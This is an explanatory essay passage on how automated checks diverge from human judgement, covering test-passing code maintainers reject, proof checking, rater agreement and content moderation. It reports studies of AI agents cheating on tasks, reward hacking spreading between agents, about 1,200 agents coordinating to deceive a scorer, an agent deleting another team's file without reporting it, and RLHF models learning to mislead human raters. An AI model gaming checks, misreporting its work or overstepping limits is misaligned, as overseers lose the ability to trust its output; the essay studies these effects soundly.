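METR (2026) repeated the comparison with *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade solutions to 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

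The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, without being told who or what had written each change. They accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejected changes were close. METR treats the 32% rejection rate as noise in the reviews and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

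Averaged over the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. If p is the average pass rate and m is the average acceptance rate, then:

p − m = 34.9

p − m/0.68 = 24.2

Solving these gives m ≈ 23% and p ≈ 58%. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, so the false-acceptance rate follows directly.

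| Changes | Pass the tests | Maintainers accept | Gap | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 58% | 23% | 35 points | 61% |
| AI-written, adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24 points | 42% |
| Human-written | 100% | 68% | 32 points | 32% |

METR reports that, after adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Before adjustment, the gap for AI-written changes is only slightly larger than the gap for human-written ones, because all the human-written changes pass. The false-acceptance rates show the difference much more clearly, with maintainers rejecting about 61% of the AI-written changes that passed and 32% of the human-written ones.

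This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. They had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in code that passed the tests in the 2025 study.

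The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poor quality. If a passing change doesn't solve the problem, the tests have missed a bug that better tests could catch. But the tests may have worked as intended if the maintainer objects to wordy code or to a style the project doesn't use. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

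The adjusted gap was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so the difference could come from the projects or from how strict the reviewers were.

It is unclear whether the gap grows as models improve. The pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. The models also differ in many ways besides how heavily their developers trained them on tests, so the study can't show that this training caused the gap. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and agents released since the study may do much better.

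### Strict tests and leaked answers

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, not to define what every correct solution must do. For example, a test might require an error message whose wording isn't in the problem description. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems. The maintainers found valid changes for only one problem. However, people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, so this error may be more common on other benchmarks.

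An agent can also pass a test by looking up the answer. In METR's 2025 study, the agent several times found the human developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those attempts. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. NIST's evaluators used a program to search records of agents' work for cheating, and people confirmed each case the evaluators reported. The evaluators say the program may have missed some cases.

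Comparing tests with human review wouldn't reveal this problem, because a maintainer would probably accept a copied human solution. The test pass rate and the maintainer acceptance rate would both rise, and the gap between them could shrink. A model may also have seen the solutions during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

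### How often agents cheat

Some agents pass a check by interfering with it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports more of the rates and describes the test's design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

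| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for individual models are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the models near the top could easily change order if the test were repeated. The difference between those models and the last two is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

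Under its definition, an agent cheats if it fools a scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It would have passed a check that measured only free space, but it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

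A cheating rate is measured over all runs, so it differs from a false-acceptance rate, which is measured only over runs that pass. If an agent passes half of its runs and successfully cheats in 4% of all runs, then 8% of its passes come from cheating. An agent that never cheats can still write code that maintainers reject. In its 2025 study, METR found no code written specially to satisfy the tests, so cheating doesn't explain why its reviewers rejected the four passing attempts.

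How often agents cheat also depends on what they're told about the check. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Some may have interpreted the task as just passing the tests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

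Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A method that beats the tests can therefore spread through a group of agents without further training.

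A similar search happened outside an experiment on cheating. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and automated judges can both be unreliable for telling which runs involved cheating. Efroni instead builds known shortcuts into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but it could miss others that an agent finds.

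### Identical bytes and unreadable source code

Even an error-free check can pass code that people find unreadable. Hobbyists who *decompile* old video games try to recover source code from the finished program. In the strictest version, they write new source code, compile it with the original developers' compiler, and compare the result with the game byte by byte. If every byte matches, the new code does exactly what the original did.

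The comparison says nothing about readability, because the compiler discards most of what makes code readable. Comments disappear, and so do the names of local variables. These two lines can compile to the same bytes:

`damage = attack - armor;`

`temp_v0 = arg0 - arg1;`

A person can see what the first line is for. The second uses the kind of names a decompiler fills in automatically, so a reader has to work out what they mean from the rest of the program.

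Hobbyists call some results "fake matches". The compiled bytes are identical to the original, but the source code contains something the original developers almost certainly didn't write, such as a loop that never repeats or a variable with no purpose, because it makes the compiler arrange its output correctly. Some hobbyists also use a program that makes random changes to the source code and keeps versions whose compiled form is closer to the original. This resembles the search that produced the fooling images of digits, because the score depends only on the compiled bytes and nothing steers the search toward readable code.

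A fake match is a complete success if the aim is only to run the game on its original hardware, but a false acceptance if the aim is source code that people can understand and change. The comparison is already exact, so the hobbyists can't fix this by making it more accurate and need to judge readability separately.

### Essays without meaning and prose that models prefer

Automated essay graders had a similar weakness long before today's language models. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into an essay. The sentences are grammatical and full of rare words, but they make no sense together. Commercial grading programs gave these essays high scores.

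Those programs estimated quality from features that tend to accompany it in students' essays, such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Students who write long, varied sentences often have something to say, so the estimate can work well on ordinary essays. BABEL produced these features without the thought that usually accompanies them, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. BABEL shows that the programs could be fooled, but not how often students fooled them.

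Language models can follow an argument much better than those graders could, so a meaningless essay is less likely to fool them, but their preferences may still differ from people's. In *AI–AI bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues asked language models to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the model-written description more often than a small group of human raters did.

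People reading the same pairs preferred the model-written descriptions less strongly than the models did, so at least part of the models' preference is for something people value less. Without the human ratings, it would be unclear whether the models preferred those descriptions simply because they were better. The study doesn't show that the models were wrong, since a choice between two descriptions has no correct answer. It also used a small group of raters, and other readers might have chosen differently.

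A preference like this matters more when developers use the judge's scores to train a model to write. If the judge gives higher scores to the style of model-written text, training will produce more of it, whether or not readers want it. The 2026 story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues included a case of over-optimization in prose, though a larger model, not people, rated the stories. METR's 2025 study raises the question of whether language models could judge the parts of a programmer's work that tests miss, such as documentation. The answer would depend on whether the judge stays reliable once developers train against it.

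### Solutions that people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models against two machine checks and tested the outputs of both on people. The models wrote step-by-step solutions to grade-school math problems. The researchers call a solution *legible* if a reader can easily tell whether it is right.

Researchers first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct final answers, so a clear explanation earned nothing extra. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

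The researchers then tried a second method, based on a game between two models. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover learns to convince the verifier. Its instructions tell it to be either "helpful", giving a correct solution, or "sneaky", giving a wrong one that looks right.
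3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the training data and train a fresh verifier on them.

Training the next verifier on the sneaky solutions exposes it to the kinds of mistake that the last one missed. This is similar to retraining an image judge during optimization, except that known answers are used to identify which solutions are wrong.

The prover's reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with other solutions to the same problem. Let V′ be the verifier's score minus the average score for that group of solutions. Let s be +1 if the solution fits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is:

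R = s · V′ if V′ is above zero

R = −1 otherwise

The formula puts strong pressure on a helpful prover to be convincing. For example, the prover gets a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution with a V′ of 0.5, and −0.5 for an equally convincing wrong one. It gets −1 for a solution that is less convincing than average, even if the answer is right.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles. A verifier could then tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

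### What the human raters found

The researchers tested legibility by asking 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, within 45 seconds each. The raters saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and got no feedback on their accuracy. The researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements in all.

Training the model only for correct answers made the raters slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, the raters made nearly twice as many errors on these heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where a person's check would be most useful.

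With the prover-verifier method, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, so the method kept solutions about as easy to check as before training but did not make them easier. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

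The time limit probably affects the size of the difference. Long solutions take longer to read, so people may have made some of the errors because they ran out of time. With ten minutes, they might have judged both kinds well. The researchers also left out about a third of the problems, those for which a model's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. Those problems may have been easier to judge, so the error rates don't describe everything the models wrote.

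In this experiment, the machine check was usually more accurate than the human raters. It compared the final answer with the known one, while the raters misjudged solutions whose answers it had graded correctly. Training widened the gap between people and the check by making good work harder for people to recognize. By contrast, a maintainer who rejects passing code for its style has noticed a real fault that the tests don't cover.

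### Why success with a small verifier might carry over

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions written for a small model were also clearer to people. This may be because a small model and a hurried person both have trouble with long or disorganized reasoning, so setting out each step plainly helps both. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, but varying the size of the verifier gave some relevant results.

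The training worked similarly with verifiers that used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest of these, the prover filled its solutions with repeated phrases about introducing useful concepts and made basic mistakes. With a verifier as large as the prover, it solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. A large verifier may follow reasoning that people can't, which would reduce the pressure on the prover to write clearly. The researchers caution that different training settings might have improved the results at either extreme.

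They also tested a prover whose only goal was to convince the verifier. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, by which point it had learned to make wrong answers convincing. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally made it harder to fool in later rounds. But human accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests that training against a judge doesn't make writing clearer to people unless the reward also depends on whether the answer is right.

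That human result is weak because it comes from a pilot study with only ten raters. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their answers. The same pilot provides the evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch. If this is correct, the method trains the same model to be easier to check under one set of instructions and better at deceiving people under another.

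*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a 2026 follow-up, tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One learns to solve problems as accurately as possible, and the other, called a translator, rewrites its solutions so they are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division of labor. The follow-up aims to make solutions checkable by less capable AI systems, so it does not replicate the result with human raters, which still rests on one team's experiment with simple math problems.

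The prover-verifier method also needs correct answers for the problems used in training. Developers could get these for some programming tasks by running tests, and the verifier might then reward code that is easier to follow as well as correct. Essays and stories usually have no correct answer, so the verifier would have to learn from people's preferences instead, and the prover could exploit the verifier's mistakes about those preferences.

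## When the check and the person disagree, which is right?

Most of the comparisons so far count an output as a failure if people reject it, but people also make mistakes. Students at Irvine failed 7% of Google's image puzzles, and raters who had 45 seconds per solution misjudged many answers to math problems.

Some disagreements are matters of taste, but others have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and in those either the person or the check can be wrong.

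### Mistakes that anyone can verify

Suppose an image generator gives a waving woman six fingers on one hand, and a model that scores image quality doesn't lower the score. A person who objects is right, as anyone can confirm by counting the fingers. Hong and colleagues found that some automated judges even tend to score visibly defective images above sound ones.

People are fairly reliable when they only have to describe what they see. In *ContextBias* (2026), three annotators answered 23 questions about what each batch of ten generated images showed, and they agreed 91.4% of the time. An automated system that answered the same questions matched the human consensus 82.6% of the time.

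### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program.

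For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated how people check code, since raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

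Thirty-five people then judged answers to the reading questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students judged the programs, had ten minutes for each, and could run the code on their own tests. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after | Raters' overall error rate |
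|---|---|---|---|
| Model of people's judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Model of Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two easy tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the first reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

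After training, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

For the programs, the raters' mistakes were identified using that full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. For the reading questions, they were identified using an answer key written by three to five people with no time limit. The reading results therefore show hurried people disagreeing with unhurried people, not with a machine.

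Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key and the full tests. These models produced more correct outputs, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests the original rewards caused most of the problem by copying the raters' weaknesses. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more mistakes.

### Errors in published proofs

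Experts can also miss mistakes in work they have studied for decades. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check step by step. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of code.

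The translation exposed errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for this theorem, which they avoided by proving it another way. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

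So mathematicians had accepted a flawed proof of a true theorem. A reader who knows where a proof is heading can fill a gap without noticing it, much as an OCR program reads a malformed letter as the correct one. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

### When people want different things

No machine check can show whether a picture is beautiful or an email sounds friendly. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) gives an example in which 22 people compared two summaries of the same post and split 11 to 11. Whichever summary a check scores higher, half of them will have chosen the other.

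More generally, suppose a share p of people prefer one of two outputs, where p is at least one half. The best a check can do is pick the majority's favorite, which agrees with a share p of people. Two people chosen at random agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

If p is 80%, the best check agrees with a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree only 68% of the time. A check can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, but it can't satisfy everyone.

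In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose a favorite, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. If every pair split people in the same proportion, the best possible check would agree with a random person about 91% of the time. If people were unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would agree only 83.8% of the time. The highest agreement a check could reach with images and annotators like these is therefore between 84% and 91%. An automated judge in *Generation Navigator* (2026) agreed with people on about 70.3% of clear choices, though it judged different images.

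Other researchers asked people for scores, choices or both. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts gave both when judging how attractive images were. Annotators in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) scored generated images on a five-point scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) had pairs of annotators score text answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) asked people only which of two images they preferred.

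| What people judged | Raters per item | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | 3 | All chose the same one for 73.8% of pairs | *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* |
| Attractiveness, by comparing images | 5 experts | Unanimous on 42.4% of pairs | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* |
| Attractiveness, by scoring images | 5 experts | Identical scores for 5.7% of images | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* |
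| Generated images, five-point scale | 3 | Identical for about 25%, within one point for about 85% | *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* |
| Written answers, five-point scale | 2 | Identical for 52.2% | *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because unanimity is harder to reach with more raters or more options. Five people who each side with the majority 90% of the time would be unanimous on only 59% of pairs.

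Agreement also depends on which people the researchers choose. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.5% agreement among its image annotators, compared with 59.9% for an earlier collection. But to take part, annotators had to match the choices of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which probably raised agreement by excluding people with different tastes. The artists themselves agreed 80% of the time.

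The rule for combining votes can also hide disagreement. *TIT-Score* (2025) had 15 annotators compare each pair of images. Under one of its rules, an image wins if at least eight annotators choose one of the two images and at least 75% of those choose the same one. If six people choose A, two choose B and seven call it a tie, A wins, though only 40% of the annotators preferred it.

Some disagreement between people comes from the instructions they are given rather than from taste. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of unanimous verdicts on correctness from 61% to 75%. People may also agree more about what is bad than about what is good. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, agreement was highest for the lowest score and fell steadily as scores rose. A check for obvious defects could therefore match people's judgments more closely than a check for excellence.

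### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker like Lean is unusually reliable because it checks only whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement means what its author intended.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on his Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of the theorem about all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts that version as properly written, although nobody could prove it.

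The statement that Anthropic's AI agents proved in 2026 does require positive numbers. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes it in four lines, so a reader who knows Lean can check it quickly even though the proof has 13 million lines. Checking Axiom's statement is harder, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

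A checked proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results. Buzzard estimates in his post that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of them, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

The checked proof may differ from the written one even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's check establishes that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is correct.

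### A problem solved in an easier form

In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used an AI system called Aristotle to prove, in Lean, a version of problem 124 from a website that catalogs the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with a list of whole numbers, called bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The task is to make other numbers by adding powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives the formal statement, which requires bases d₁, d₂, … of at least 3 with:

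1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … ≥ 1

For 3, 4 and 7, this sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made this way.

The answer depends on whether the powers include d⁰ = 1. If they do, a short argument works. Take any power x on the list and add up all the smaller ones. For a base d, these are 1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹, where dᵐ is the first power of d that is at least x. Their total is:

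(dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition above. So each power exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by at most 1, which guarantees that there are no gaps.

In the harder version, the powers start at d or higher, so the total of the smaller powers can fall further below x and the argument fails. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, you can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

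Aristotle proved the easier version. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, commented in the Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version in 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper, and the new proof did not seem to address it. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and written it down wrongly, a possibility Lean can't check.

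Technically correct answers often miss the intended question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 promising solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The agent had often misunderstood a technical term that has several accepted meanings. If a proof checker had accepted exactly those 63, 50 of them (79%) would have been false acceptances, even though the checker had made no mistakes.

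Automated provers can also help people find incorrectly written statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. Contributors have corrected 291 statements in the collection that did not match the intended meaning. The maintainers regularly run provers on the collection. When a prover quickly proves or disproves a supposedly hard problem, they check whether someone wrote it down wrongly.

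### Is human judgement the standard?

Ma and colleagues call human evaluation the "gold standard" for preferences about generated images. On this view, the judgement of the intended audience, given enough time and information, defines success for anything made for people. If those people look carefully at a poster and still find it ugly, a high machine score doesn't show that they're wrong. Supporters of this view can also accept the results of Wen and colleagues, since people with unlimited time wrote the answer key that exposed the hurried raters' mistakes.

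It is hard to decide when someone has thought long enough about a judgement. A verdict reached in ten minutes might change after an hour. Experts had decades to examine the arguments behind the classification of finite simple groups, and some of those arguments were still wrong.

Others treat human judgement as one fallible measurement among several. Wallach, Desai and colleagues call evaluating generative AI "a social science measurement challenge" in the title of a 2025 position paper, which *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) cites. On this view, researchers should say what a rating is supposed to measure and then test whether it does. This easily explains how a confident rater can be wrong about a program. It works less well for beauty, because a rating of beauty can only be tested against other people's reactions. People also write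 the software tests and formal definitions that serve as the other measurements.

Whether to trust the check or the person depends largely on whether the quality being judged depends on people's opinions. A program that returns the wrong number is still wrong if every rater approves of it, while a joke fails if nobody finds it funny.

| Quality | What can settle a disagreement | Role of human judgement |
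|---|---|---|
| Beauty, tone or humor | The reactions of the intended audience | The standard |
| Clarity of a sign or explanation | Whether the intended readers understand it | Their understanding is the standard, but their opinion of its clarity is only evidence |
| Correct objects and anatomy in a picture | Close inspection and the prompt | One measurement, usually a good one |
| What a program returns | The specification and thorough tests | One measurement, often a weak one |
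| Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | A proof checker | One measurement, weaker than the checker |
| Whether a formal statement says what its author meant | The author, or experts who know the subject | The standard |

Many outputs have several of these qualities at once. Running a function can show that a maintainer is wrong about what it returns, but not that they are wrong to find the code ugly.

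## What follows for automated oversight of generated content?

Companies produce and publish far more content than people could review, so software does most of the checking. Anyone who relies on that software needs to know what share of the outputs it accepts are good, and whether that share will stay the same after the generator changes.

### How companies check content

The cheapest tool for checking generated content is a classifier that gives a picture or a piece of text one of a few fixed labels, such as "hate" or "violence". An automated judge costs more to run, but it can apply written rules and explain its verdict. People then review a sample of the results, along with appeals and the most serious cases. Similarly, in training, developers often have a cheap judge score every output and a stronger judge or a person look at a few.

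Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies for content review. In early tests, the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts.

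Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the share would exceed 90% for some formats by the end of the year. These figures cover content in general, not only AI-generated content.

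In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) also quotes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because a system can do better on average and worse in some languages. Meta's figures are also relative, so a 13% reduction could mean a fall from 100 wrong removals per 1,000 to 87, or from 10 to 8.7.

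### How many accepted outputs are good?

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are good. A check that passes 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones accepts 95 good outputs and 45 bad ones. The check judges 95% of all outputs correctly, but only 68% of the outputs it accepts are good, because the generator makes nine bad outputs for every good one.

Now suppose optimizing against the check raises the pass rate of bad outputs to 50%. The check still accepts 95 good outputs and now 450 bad ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are good falls to 17%. The check hasn't changed, but its 5% error rate was an average over the bad outputs the generator used to make, and the generator now makes different ones.

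| Generator | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Pass rate | Share of accepted outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 95 | 45 | 14% | 68% |
| After, still with 100 good outputs | 95 | 450 | 54.5% | 17% |
| After, with 300 good outputs | 285 | 350 | 63.5% | 45% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see a large improvement in both cases. In the last row the generator really has improved, since it makes three times as many good outputs, but an accepted output is still less likely to be good than before. To bring the share of accepted outputs that are good back to 68%, about 53% of all the generator's outputs would have to be good.

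The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds that an accepted output is good = (good outputs / bad outputs) × (pass rate of good outputs / pass rate of bad outputs)

The second factor is 0.95/0.05, or 19, before optimization and 1.9 afterwards. Making the check more lenient toward good outputs would hardly help, because their pass rate can rise only from 95% to 100%.

Developers can correct for errors they have measured. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a set of human-labeled outputs to estimate how often a judge passes good and bad ones, and then adjusts the judge's results. If p is the overall pass rate, a is the pass rate of good outputs and b is the pass rate of bad ones, then:

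share of all outputs that are good = (p − b) / (a − b)

Before optimization this gives (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 10%, which is correct. If the developers keep using the old values of a and b after optimization, it gives (0.545 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 55%, although the true share is still 10%. They would need new human labels for the new generator's outputs. The paper tests labeled sets whose share of good outputs differs from the real share, but the judge's error rates stay fixed in that test, and optimization changes those rates.

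### Do automated judges agree with people?

An automated judge can apply the same instructions to millions of outputs, but it can replace human raters only if it reaches similar verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

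The judges also had exploitable weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each list with reworded copies of its own items. Two of the three judges each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. Swapping the order of two very similar answers also changed GPT-4's verdict about a third of the time.

In some recent studies, automated judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and an automated judge decided whether chatbot responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behavior. The judge agreed with people in 86.7% of comparisons, and people agreed with one another in 88.9%.

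In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. The three researchers independently classified the same texts using the same instructions. All the models except an older, weaker one agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Paid crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that also divided the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement. Many of the disagreements therefore seem to come from ambiguous texts or rules rather than model errors.

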